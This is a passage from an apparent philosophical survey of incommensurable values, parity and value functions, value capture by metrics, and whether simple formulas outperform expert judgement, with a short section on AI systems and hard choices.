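Raz and Chang both treat the first and third premises as things we can know. But very different careers are hard to compare, and perhaps we can't tell which is better. On this view, a complete ranking and a value function exist but we don't know what they are, and someone who sees no evidence that either career is better wrongly concludes that neither is.

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) retells an example from Chang in which ignorance seems unlikely. A diner tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to her. She finds both delicious and neither better. Whipped cream would improve the pie, but it still wouldn't taste better to her than the sorbet. She seems to know everything relevant, because she is the authority on what tastes good to her.

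People can misjudge their own tastes, so the example does not refute the ignorance view, but it does show that the view has a consequence that is hard to accept. If the pie and the sorbet have exact places in a complete ranking by tastiness, then either the pie was already ahead or some exact amount of cream makes it at least as tasty as the sorbet. Whichever is true would be a fact about how the desserts taste to the diner, yet she cannot discover it by tasting them.

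Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes a similar point about Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Even if he knew exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, he might have no view about which choice was better. But knowing the outcomes wouldn't tell him how to weigh them, so those who blame ignorance for his lack of a view can reply that he is ignorant of how to weigh them.

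### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Another possibility is that nothing settles which career is better, just as nothing settles whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Elson explains that baldness depends on the number of hairs, their thickness and where they grow, but there is no exact rate at which thicker hair makes up for fewer hairs. If Hank has fewer hairs spread thinly over his head, and Henry has more hairs in a ring around his, it may be indeterminate who is balder. Similarly, if the rate at which excitement makes up for expense is vague, it can be indeterminate which holiday is better for Katie.

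On this view, it is indeterminate whether law is better, music is better or they are equal, though it may be definitely true that one of the three relations holds. The third premise of the small improvement argument, that law with the raise is not better than music, is then neither true nor false.

Elson favours vagueness because it is the simpler explanation. Everyone already accepts that words such as "bald" and "heap" are vague, and it would be surprising if "better" were not. If this vagueness explains why some choices are so puzzling, we don't need to assume a new relation or a special failure of comparison.

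John Broome made a bolder argument in 1997, that vagueness rules out incommensurability. It rests on what he calls the collapsing principle, which for the two careers is that if it is false that music is better than law, and not false that law is better than music, then law is better than music. Broome holds that the principle applies to every comparative, including "heavier" and "balder".

His argument, which Rabinowicz sets out for the question of whether adding people to the world makes it better, also works for salaries. If the lawyer's pay rises far enough, law is clearly the better career. Suppose that over some range of lower salaries the careers are definitely incommensurable. The top of this range is surely blurred, so at some salary it is indeterminate whether law is better than music or still incommensurable with it. Music is definitely not better at that salary, since it wasn't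 better when law paid less. By the collapsing principle, law is then definitely better, which contradicts the indeterminacy. So if the top of the range is blurred, the careers are not definitely incommensurable at any salary in it.

Erik Carlson offers a counterexample to the principle. He imagines two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equal in everything that clearly makes a philosopher good. Alf has greater rhetorical skill, but it is indeterminate whether that makes someone a better philosopher. It is false that Beth is better than Alf, and not false that Alf is better than Beth. The principle therefore implies that Alf is definitely better, even though it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. Broome doubts that the relevance of a feature could be indeterminate in this way.

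Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to the collapsing principle that doesn't involve value. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is definitely not lighter than the original bronze, and definitely not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together. The principle then implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the original bronze and definitely lighter than the two together. The statue would therefore include only some of the crown, which is absurd.

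Elson agrees that the counterexamples are decisive, and his argument from economy does not use the principle. Without it, though, some vague comparisons seem very different from Raz's example of the careers. The comparison of Alf and Beth is one, because anyone who has to hire the better philosopher can safely hire Alf. Rabinowicz thinks vagueness and incommensurability can both exist, so that a comparison may be vague at the edges of a range and definitely fail within it.

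Chang distinguishes indeterminacy from parity by whether a person may decide by tossing a coin. In *Human in the Loop!*, she says that when a vague word makes it indeterminate which option is better, people may sharpen the word however they like, so they may as well toss a coin. When options are on a par, she thinks the way they compare never permits a coin toss. Wang, however, considers it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona even when they are incommensurable, and objects to a coin toss only when the stakes are as high as they were for Sartre's student.

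### The argument from ordinary comparisons

Dorr and colleagues defend complete comparability by looking at how people reason with words such as "better", "funnier" and "more beautiful". The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds undeniable. But if the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The inference from "Alex had no more fun than Sam" to "Sam had at least as much fun as Alex" would fail in the same way.

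These inferences seem to work for any such word, even an invented one whose meaning we don't know. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is a general principle they call Comparability: if two things can be compared in respect of some quality, then one of them has it at least as much as the other. The condition that they can be compared excludes nonsense such as asking whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. Dorr and colleagues also set aside phrases that only look like ordinary comparatives, such as "at least as interested in every subject as", which they take to combine a separate comparison for each subject. If Hilary is more interested in mathematics and Logan is more interested in physics, neither is at least as interested in every subject as the other.

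An opponent can accept that the inferences sound valid but suggest that this is because people ordinarily assume that the things they compare are comparable, and so overlook cases where they are not. Dorr and colleagues would need to show that their explanation is better for difficult cases such as the two careers, where many people's intuitions go against Comparability. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that opponents may treat these as more reasons to reject it.

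Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) answers another set of arguments against the possibility of incomparable options. These arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. If the principle is right, two incomparable careers can never lie on opposite sides of the line between good and not good.

Comparability requires that law be better than music, worse than it or equal to it. Someone who accepts this can still hold that nobody knows which relation obtains, or that vagueness makes it indeterminate which does. Comparability conflicts only with the view, held by Raz, Chang and others, that all three relations can definitely fail to obtain.

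### Opposite preferences that are both permissible

Rabinowicz explains parity without introducing a new kind of preference. He starts from the idea that being good means being something people ought to favour. One option is better than another if people are required to prefer it, and two options are equally good if people are required to be indifferent between them. Law and music are on a par if people are permitted to prefer law to music and also permitted to prefer music to law.

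Rabinowicz uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, not a judgement that one option is better. If preferring an option meant judging it better, someone who knew that two options were on a par could not prefer either without making a mistake.

To show how this works, he adds a slightly improved Mozart, who lived longer and composed another Requiem and a couple of operas. Assume that exactly three preference orderings are permissible:

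| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Improved Mozart | Michelangelo | Improved Mozart |
| Middle | Mozart | Improved Mozart | Mozart and Michelangelo, tied |
| Bottom | Michelangelo | Mozart | |

The improved Mozart ranks above the real one in every ordering, so he is the better artist. Michelangelo ranks above both Mozarts in one ordering and below both in another, so he is on a par with each of them. The premises of the small improvement argument are all true here, even though every ordering in the table is complete.

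Rabinowicz also allows gaps in a preference ordering, where a person neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Two options are incomparable if a gap is the only permissible attitude. His most promising example is Sophie's choice of which of her two children to save, where it may be wrong to prefer either child and just as wrong to be indifferent. There are then four possible attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference and a gap. At least one must be permissible, which leaves fifteen possible combinations of permissible attitudes (2⁴ − 1). This is many more than the single relation Chang adds to better, worse and equal, but Rabinowicz says only that the combinations are logically possible.

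One objection concerns cases in which some permissible orderings rank law above music and all the others rank them equally. Law is then at least as good as music, and music is not at least as good as law, but law is not better, because preferring it is not required. Dorr and colleagues find this unacceptable, since being better seems to be nothing more than being at least as good when the reverse is not true. Johan Gustafsson objects that if Chang's reasoning establishes a fourth relation between values, it should also establish a fourth kind of preference, which Rabinowicz's account leaves out.

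### Several value functions in place of one

If each permissible ordering is complete and has a value function, numbers can still represent the choice between law and music. Suppose a student scores each career for security, s, and creativity, c. Law gets s = 8 and c = 3, music gets s = 3 and c = 8, and the raise increases law's security score to 9. She thinks it reasonable to give somewhat more weight to either security or creativity, so she uses two value functions, 3s + 2c and 2s + 3c.

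| Career | 3s + 2c | 2s + 3c |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 30 | 25 |
| Law with raise | 33 | 27 |
| Music | 25 | 30 |

One option is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on every function. It is better if it also scores higher on at least one, a rule that avoids the objection from Dorr and colleagues. The raise makes the law career better, since its score rises from 30 to 33 on one function and from 25 to 27 on the other. But the functions rank law and music differently both before and after the raise, so law is incommensurable with music in both cases. A raise that brought law's security score to 11 would make law better than music, because law would then score 39 and 31, higher than music on both functions.

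Adding the two columns would give each option a single number again and bring back the original problem. Law and music would both score 55 and law with the raise would score 60, so a few extra dollars would decide the choice. Robert Aumann proved in 1962 that, under suitable conditions, incomplete preferences over lotteries still allow a single function that gives the preferred lottery a higher average whenever there is a preference. But a lottery can have a higher average without being preferred. Likewise, the sum of the columns correctly ranks law with the raise above law without it, but also ranks it above music, which the student does not accept.

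A set of functions avoids this. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, some set of functions represents them exactly. One lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its average is at least as high under every function in the set. Of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, they dropped only completeness entirely.

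For options without chance, such a set is easy to construct. Each option z gets its own function, which gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to all the others. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so every function gives x at least as high a number as y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. So any transitive ranking has a set of value functions, however many pairs of options it leaves unranked.

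The set also helps with a puzzle that Caspar Hare raised about risk. A coin toss will decide the student's career. Under one plan she gets law with the raise on heads, and music with the same raise on tails. Under the other she gets music on heads and law on tails, with no raise either way. The plan with the raises seems better, since it gives the same chances of the same careers with more money. But on heads, law with the raise is not better than music, and on tails, music with the raise is not better than law. Hare thinks she should choose the plan with the raises, and that plan also scores higher on both of her value functions. Music with the raise scores 28 and 32, so the plan averages 30.5 and 29.5, against 27.5 on both functions for the plan without raises.

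The same set of value functions fits several diagnoses of Raz's example, so it can't show which is right. For Rabinowicz, each function is a permissible way of valuing the careers. Someone who blames vagueness can treat each function as one way of making "better" precise, and someone who blames ignorance can say that one function is correct but nobody knows which. A set of value functions also can't distinguish parity from incomparability in Rabinowicz's sense, because each function gives every option a number and so compares every pair.

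### The claim that AI systems need a fourth relation

Chang argues that designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems assume that, of any two options, one must be better or the two must be equal. She calls this the trichotomy assumption, and she wants systems to recognise when options are on a par and refer them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project to build simplified models of this kind. A recruitment system, for example, would flag two differently qualified candidates as a hard choice, and the hiring committee would then clarify which values matter most for the job. In *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in Cherwell, she predicted that AI systems that don't do this will come to act against human values.

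Goodman goes further and concludes from Chang's theory that human values cannot always be represented by numbers, and that AI cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices. He reasons that machine learning systems are trained to maximise or minimise a single number, and no single number can represent options on a par. He also doubts that a machine could learn someone's reward function by watching her choose. If Alice takes the pie over the sorbet, she may think it better, equal or on a par, and her choice doesn't show which.

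Goodman is right about single numbers if parity exists, but a set of value functions is also a quantitative representation. His main example is algorithmic fairness. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions of fairness generally cannot all hold at once. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par, but the proof shows only that designers have to give something up. One definition could still be the best overall, just as one car may be the best choice even if no car is both the fastest and the cheapest.

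Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that hard choices matter for AI but criticises their arguments. He says they don't specify which kinds of AI they mean or what would go wrong if a system failed to recognise a hard choice. He also says they apply a theory of human practical reason to systems that may not respond to reasons, and that they offer no constructive proposal. The last criticism seems unfair to Chang, who proposes that systems should recognise hard choices and involve people in them.

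Wang's account starts from the two usual ways of handling several objectives. Engineers can combine the objectives into one weighted score, which produces a complete ranking and so rules out incommensurability from the start. Or they can list the Pareto optimal options, meaning those for which no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. This list doesn't identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on it, although nobody would find that choice hard. So could two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally.

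The student's two value functions do better on both counts. A law career with a security score of 100 and a creativity score of 2 is not a Pareto improvement on the original, because creativity falls from 3 to 2. But it scores 304 and 206 on the two functions, against 30 and 25 for the original, so it is clearly better. Two options are equal when they tie on every function, and incommensurable when each scores higher than the other on at least one function. Someone still has to decide which functions belong in the set, and a set that is too wide or too narrow will misidentify which choices are hard.

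Wang explores an ensemble as a possible remedy. He notes that his argument does not apply directly to large language models, which can describe a choice as hard when someone asks for advice.

Chang thinks that people can resolve a hard choice by committing themselves to an option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A student who commits herself to music then has more reason to be a clarinettist than a lawyer, although the careers were on a par before. Wang doesn't think current AI systems can do anything similar, because they would have to revise their own objectives. He is also unsure whether people should want to give them that much autonomy.

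## How numbers can mislead even when a ranking exists

Suppose the student choosing between law and music has ranked every career open to her, so a value function can represent her ranking exactly. Even when a ranking is complete, critics object that the numbers hide why an option is good, that using them assumes fixed rates of exchange between goods, that they leave out attitudes such as love and respect, and that using them changes what people care about.

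### What a number leaves out

In *Quantity and Quality*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky writes that a number does not show where it came from. If someone adds five and eight and tells a friend only the answer, thirteen, the friend cannot work out which numbers were added. Minsky thinks this loss is unavoidable because making two different things comparable requires ignoring their differences. He adds that people tend to stop thinking once they have compared magnitudes.

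This loss matters when circumstances change. Suppose a tenant scores flats by adding points for sun and quiet. One flat gets 6 for sun and 1 for quiet, and another gets 2 and 5, so both total 7. Then the city bans lorries at night, which raises any quiet score below 3 to 3. The first flat now totals 9 and the second still totals 7, but a tenant who had written down only the original totals could not calculate the new ones.

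A tenant who uses a value function can still go back to her notes on each flat if she keeps them. The reasons are lost only when someone passes on the number alone, as a letting agent might with a list of overall scores. Minsky himself accepts that people who must turn either left or right sometimes have no way to choose except by a common currency. The ranking is enough to make that choice, but explaining it to a flatmate, or looking for a third flat that beats both, also requires the reasons.

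Edmonds describes how this kind of loss causes errors in computer simulations of societies. Suppose a programmer gives each simulated individual a random number as a label. Later, another programmer needs to break ties between equally fit individuals and lets the higher label win, which seems as good as tossing a coin. This works while ties are rare, but if harsh conditions push everyone's fitness to the minimum, the individuals with the highest labels keep winning. Edmonds says a similar confusion affected a real model, published in 2001 by Riolo and colleagues, who attributed a result to tolerance between individuals when it came from how the program broke ties.

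Edmonds also argues that no fixed set of measures can capture some properties, such as the variety of species in a region. Whatever traits an ecologist measures, a new species may differ in a trait not on the list, and the measurements will not reflect the variety it adds. That variety matters in practice because it raises the chance that some species will survive an unforeseen catastrophe, such as the arrival of a new kind of predator. Edmonds accepts that the ecologist can later devise a measure that shows the increase, so his example is a good reason not to fix the list of measures in advance. But if someone has already ranked several regions by variety, numbers can represent that ranking like any other.

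### Trade-offs that change with the situation

Many scoring formulas use fixed weights, such as two points for every hour of sun and one for every hour of quiet. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, uses chess to argue that people do not make trade-offs at fixed rates. Early in a game nobody can calculate which moves lead to a win, so players go by rough indicators: how many pieces they have, how far their pawns have advanced, how many central squares they control and how much time they have left. How much of one a player will give up for another depends on the position and the opponent. Edmonds thinks it might even differ between two matches that reach the same position against the same opponent.

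Suppose a chess player gives a position 1 point for each of her pawns and w points for each central square she controls. In the opening she gives up a pawn to gain two central squares, which fits the formula only if 2w is more than 1. Near the end of the game she refuses the same exchange, which fits only if 2w is less than 1, so no single w fits both decisions.

But a value function doesn't need fixed weights. The player could set w at 0.7 while most of the pieces are on the board and at 0.3 when few remain, which fits both decisions. She could also score each position as a whole, without weights. If both sides play perfectly, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, so the numbers 1, ½ and 0 would rank all positions correctly. Nobody knows this function in full, but chess programs that choose moves by approximate numerical scores beat the best human players.

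Edmonds also suspects that the trade-off results from the player's deliberation and does not drive it. She studies the position and decides to give up the pawn, and only then is there a rate at which she exchanged pawns for squares. A function fitted to her move afterwards would not explain it, and would be useful only if it also predicted her moves in other positions. If she decides differently when the same position comes up again, she may have had no settled ranking before she decided. That would be a reason to doubt that her ranking is complete, which is a different objection from saying that numbers misrepresent a ranking she has.

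According to Edmonds, a single function also handles changes of goal badly. He imagines a soldier who wants to reach a certain place, survive and harm the enemy, but then finds that he cannot reach the place. Edmonds thinks it makes more sense to say that the soldier's goals have changed than that reaching the place has lost its utility. However, neither his goals nor that utility has to change. The soldier can still rank the outcomes in which he reaches the place above all others, and choose the best outcome he can still achieve.

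People also sometimes switch back and forth between two courses of action while their surroundings change slowly in one direction. Edmonds says a single function could produce this only if it were highly complex and counter-intuitive, but sometimes a simple one is enough. For example, a person who most enjoys being outdoors at 22°C stays in when it is freezing, goes out as the day warms up and comes back in when it gets too hot, although the temperature has only risen. Erratic switching is harder to explain this way. It may fit better with Edmonds's own explanation that the person is trying out different ideas of what her goals are and finds none satisfactory for long.

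### Goods that call for different attitudes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. It is fitting to love one's children, respect strangers, admire a great painting and simply use a hammer. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what to notice, feel and do. Respecting a stranger, for example, means not reading her diary even if it would be entertaining, while using a hammer requires no such restraint. A common scale shows only that one good has more value than another, as if all goods called for the same attitude in different amounts.

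Anderson applies this idea to cost-benefit analysis. Economists often use the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs to estimate how much money it is worth spending to prevent a death. Anderson objects that a worker may take such a job because she has a family to support, so her choice doesn't show that she thinks her life has a price.

Her argument is strong against reading a price as a complete account of what people value, but weaker against numbers that only record a ranking. A woman can rank spending Sunday with her sick father above going to a concert, and give the two options the numbers 2 and 1, without implying that her love for her father is a stronger version of her liking for music. She can also capture some differences in attitude by describing her options in more detail, such as by treating helping a friend for nothing and doing the same favour for a fee as two options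 with separate numbers.

Some attitudes can't be included in a description of options, because people cannot choose them. The woman can choose to visit her father, but she cannot simply choose to visit him out of love. Whether she visits out of love matters to both of them, but a ranking of her options leaves it out. Consulting the numbers can also itself be the wrong attitude. If her father learned that she had compared scores before coming, he might be hurt even though visiting him had scored highest, much as the man in Raz's example would take offence at an offer of money to leave his wife.

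Defenders of value functions can accept all of this, since the function records only which option is better and is not meant to express love or respect. Anderson would still object that starting with a ranking of outcomes leaves out the attitudes that make the ranking matter. In her view, people have reason to care about outcomes mainly because they have reason to care about the people, animals and things involved.

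### Value capture

Numbers can also change the ranking they are supposed to represent. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. But her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a clear count of their steps and no similar measure of art or friendship.

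Nguyen calls this value capture. It begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one. That version comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life, without their adapting it to their own circumstances. They may not notice the change. An academic might still say that she cares about truth and understanding but judge her articles by how often others cite them.

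A person can use a Fitbit without value capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after months at a laptop might aim for a set number of steps each day, because "feel better in my body" is hard to act on in a busy week. After a few months she asks whether she does feel better, and she keeps, changes or abandons the target accordingly, so she is still judging it by her fuller idea of health. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started this way and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

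Nguyen considers three possible harms: people lose control over the details of their own values, an explicit formula is too crude for what they care about, and a standardised value does not fit the particular person. He is undecided about the first and leaves the second to other work. His argument for the third draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their lives go. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and trying to move with delicacy and control, and his climbing trips left him happy and rested. If he had let the difficulty scale decide what counted as success, he would have had no reason to change.

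Nguyen argues that value capture can be harmful even when nobody forces or deceives the person. People buy Fitbits for extra motivation, and they often get it, but he objects that they also get a goal somebody else designed for general use.

A better metric would not solve the problem, in his view, because large institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, each being as much land as an average family needed to live on, so a hide in a fertile valley was smaller than a hide in a desert. The hide showed more than the acre does about what land was worth to a family, but only people who knew the area could judge how big one was, so a distant government could not administer it. Similarly, a teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future lawyer, but an admissions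 officer cannot sort thousands of applicants by written comments and compares their grade averages instead.

Nguyen's main evidence that value capture occurs comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often chose a school by reading about its mission, talking to people and visiting. Espeland and Sauder examined online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. Some applicants had a practical reason to follow the rankings, because employers look at them too, but the majority seemed to care about rank for its own sake. These discussions are fairly good evidence that value capture happens, but weaker evidence of how much worse the applicants' lives went as a result, which is the harm Nguyen's argument is about.

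Nguyen's book *The Score*, published in January 2026, develops the idea for general readers. An episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, also called *The Score*, retells the book's opening story, in which philosophy's journal rankings took the joy out of Nguyen's work. He nearly left the profession before he gave up on the rankings and followed his own curiosity. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book's main contrast is that keeping score encourages creativity in games but makes institutions rigid and distorts their values. Nguyen's earlier paper explains this partly by describing games as a brief refuge from the difficulty of real values, since a player knows exactly what to aim for and how well she has done. An institution's metric is just as clear, but people who adopt it simplify a goal that they pursue outside any game.

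If John and Shelley originally preferred an evening at the opera to a few thousand steps, the step count was never an accurate value function for them, because an accurate one would have given the opera the higher number. If the Fitbit then changed their preferences, their new ranking might match the step count exactly. A simple number can therefore fit someone's choices perfectly because it has already changed them. A representation theorem can't show whether this has happened, because it doesn't cover how a person came to have her preferences.

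Nguyen also thinks much of the harm comes from scale and would occur even if people set the numbers themselves. In a slightly fictionalised example, he describes helping his university's humanities departments agree on demands to make of the administration. They settled on 5 per cent more academic posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for creative work, but the departments left it out because they had no way to track it over the years. He thinks such losses are worth accepting when the goal requires many people to act together, as with cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population. He sees much less reason for everyone to share one definition of fitness or good music.

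### Replacing the numbers with values

Theorists can also mistake a feature of the numbers for a feature of what the numbers represent. This is a particular risk in theories about how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. In 1951 Arrow asked how to combine each person's ranking of the alternatives into an overall ranking. He proved that no method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single person's interests always decide the overall ranking. Sen suggested that the method needs more information, and he replaced each person's ranking with a utility function.

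But utility functions have arbitrary units. Doubling all the numbers could mean that everyone is twice as well off or only that the unit is half as big. Sen's framework cannot distinguish these cases, so theorists who use it usually require the overall ranking to stay the same in both.

*Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) removes the ambiguity by replacing the numbers with the values themselves, where a value is the degree to which something is good for a person. The theorist then states directly how these values relate: whether they have only an order, whether some differences between them are bigger than others, and whether one person's values can be compared with another's. An ethical rule takes each person's values as input and returns an overall ranking.

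Suppose a lorry approaches a bridge with a weight limit of ten tonnes. Converting tonnes to pounds changes the numbers for both the lorry's weight and the limit, so it does not affect whether the lorry may cross. Doubling the lorry's weight may well affect this, because the limit stays the same. An ethical rule can likewise refer to a fixed amount of well-being. Kolm-Pollak prioritarianism, for example, gives extra weight to people who are worse off. It ranks outcomes by adding up −e^(−v/λ) for each person, where v is the person's well-being and λ is a fixed positive amount of well-being. A higher total means a better outcome.

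Suppose two people can either share equally, with well-being λ each, or have λ/2 and 2λ. The table gives the totals, first for these amounts and then with everyone's well-being halved.

| | Equal outcome | Unequal outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amounts | −0.736 | −0.742 | Equal |
| Everyone half as well off | −1.213 | −1.147 | Unequal |

If only the unit had changed, the number for λ would have changed too, so the ratio v/λ and the verdict would have stayed the same. The verdict changes here because everyone is really worse off while λ stays fixed. The usual requirement on utility functions treats the two cases alike and so rules out Kolm-Pollak prioritarianism, which Nebel's framework allows.

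The framework also offers a way around Arrow's result that needs only each person's own ranking. The rule sets one level of well-being for each person and favors the outcome that puts more people above their levels. If outcomes tie, the first person's interests decide, then the second person's, and so on. This rule never compares one person's well-being with another's, and it isn't a dictatorship, because the count of people comes before any one person's interests. The rule isn't very attractive, but Nebel uses it only to show that theorists don't have to accept a dictatorship just because they lack information about well-being.

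Rules like these depend on special levels or amounts, and perhaps no evidence could show which ones are correct. Nebel admits that a theory without them is preferable, all else equal, but he doesn't think this is decisive, because the correct ethical theory may not be the simplest and we may not be able to know everything about it.

Even adding values together is a convention. Suppose the numbers 1 and 2 represent two values, and 3 represents the value they make together. If we relabel every value by raising e to the power of its old number, we have to multiply instead, since e¹ × e² = e³. Nebel says that a utilitarian doesn't need to insist on sums, although utilitarianism is often stated as the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. The way the values combine matters, whichever arithmetic we use to represent it.

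Nebel's framework is less helpful in answering Minsky's complaint. Each value in it is still a single degree of goodness for a person, so two lives can have the same value for entirely different reasons. It also assumes that each person's values form a complete order. Nebel wants to ensure that conditions stated in numbers follow from facts about well-being, not to stop people using numbers.

### The record of simple formulas

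A doctor or an admissions committee that distrusts numbers still has to combine many considerations into one judgement. Psychologists have spent decades comparing how well people and formulas do this. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as a person thinking about the information informally, perhaps discussing it with others, and the mechanical method as using a fixed procedure, such as an equation, to get the answer. Paul Meehl reviewed the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* and found that formulas predicted better than experts.

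Statisticians had usually chosen the weights in those studies' formulas to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that much cruder formulas also work. One of his studies followed 111 students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the teaching staff rated them from 1, for students who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding ones. Dawes then compared three ways of predicting these ratings from what the department knew at admission. He measured how well each one's predictions correlated with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be no better than chance.

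| Method of prediction | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| Average rating by the admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Test score, undergraduate grades and selectivity of previous college, with fitted weights | 0.38 |
| The same three measures, weighted equally | 0.48 |

None of these predictions is very accurate, and the committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students because its rating scale had changed slightly from year to year. Dawes explains that equal weights beat fitted ones here because fitted weights are unstable and partly reflect accidents of the sample unless there are many cases for each measure, perhaps fifteen or twenty.

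Equal weighting requires the measures to be on comparable scales. Dawes imagines one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If we add the raw numbers, the first applicant wins by 753.3 to 683.7, because the grades barely affect the total. But he says that serious applicants' test scores run from about 500 to 800 and their grades from 3.0 to 4.0. If we measure how far up each range an applicant is, as a fraction of the range, the first gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second wins. Dawes is not surprised that people who compare such figures in their heads do worse than a formula.

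Dawes's best-known example began in a bar, where a doctor asked whether one of his crude formulas could predict how well the doctor and his wife got along. Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In a colleague's records of 42 couples, only two of the 30 who called themselves happy argued more often than they had sex, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Later studies in Oregon, Missouri and Texas found the same pattern. The correlation between this score and happiness was 0.40 among 27 people in Oregon and 0.81 among 28 couples in Texas. The Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping count, which may have made the correlation higher. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) warns against asking people to rate their happiness after keeping count, because one woman decided to get a divorce when she saw her totals.

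In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients, recorded several features of each sample and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people, and especially experts, are good at knowing what information to look for but bad at combining it.

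Psychologists have also built formulas that imitate a particular expert by finding the weights that best reproduce her past judgements. Graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and the formula imitating each graduate student did better than the graduate student. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74 per cent right on average, against 72 per cent for the formulas that imitated them. Another psychologist then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72 per cent of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated.

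These results bear on Edmonds's claim about trade-offs. If experts had changed their weights from case to case in response to relevant differences, a formula that kept their weights fixed should have done worse than they did. It usually did better, so much of the variation was probably inconsistency. The same may not be true of chess. Dawes says that such formulas work when a higher score on each measure points towards a better result regardless of the other scores, and the value of a central square may not meet that condition.

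Overall, formulas have predicted modestly better than experts. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies and found that formulas almost always did as well as experts or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, by 13 per cent in its most rigorous set of studies.

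The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that some experts making important decisions should defer to a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate. They acknowledge that discovering the formula takes expertise. Dawes similarly relies on people to choose the variables and to know whether a higher value of each is better or worse. People must therefore do the qualitative work that Minsky worried about losing before they can use the formula.

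### What the prediction studies leave open

In all of these studies, someone had already decided what to predict. Survival time and bankruptcy are easy to check, and hardly anyone would dispute that doctors and banks should care about them. The Oregon ratings are a more debatable goal. Dawes chose them partly because the staff's opinions largely determined what job a student got, but a department might reasonably want to admit people who will do original work that their teachers don't appreciate. The study shows that a formula predicted the ratings better than the committee did, but it cannot show that the department should want the students who would be rated highest.

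Dawes discusses a goal he calls "professional self-actualization", which nobody can measure at the time of admission. He has no precise definition of it, and even with one, researchers could not measure it until at least twenty years after the students graduated. He suggests that a department could still combine test scores, grades and letters of recommendation with simple weights. That may be sensible, but the department would have no outcomes of its own to check the formula against, so it would be relying on the success of formulas elsewhere.

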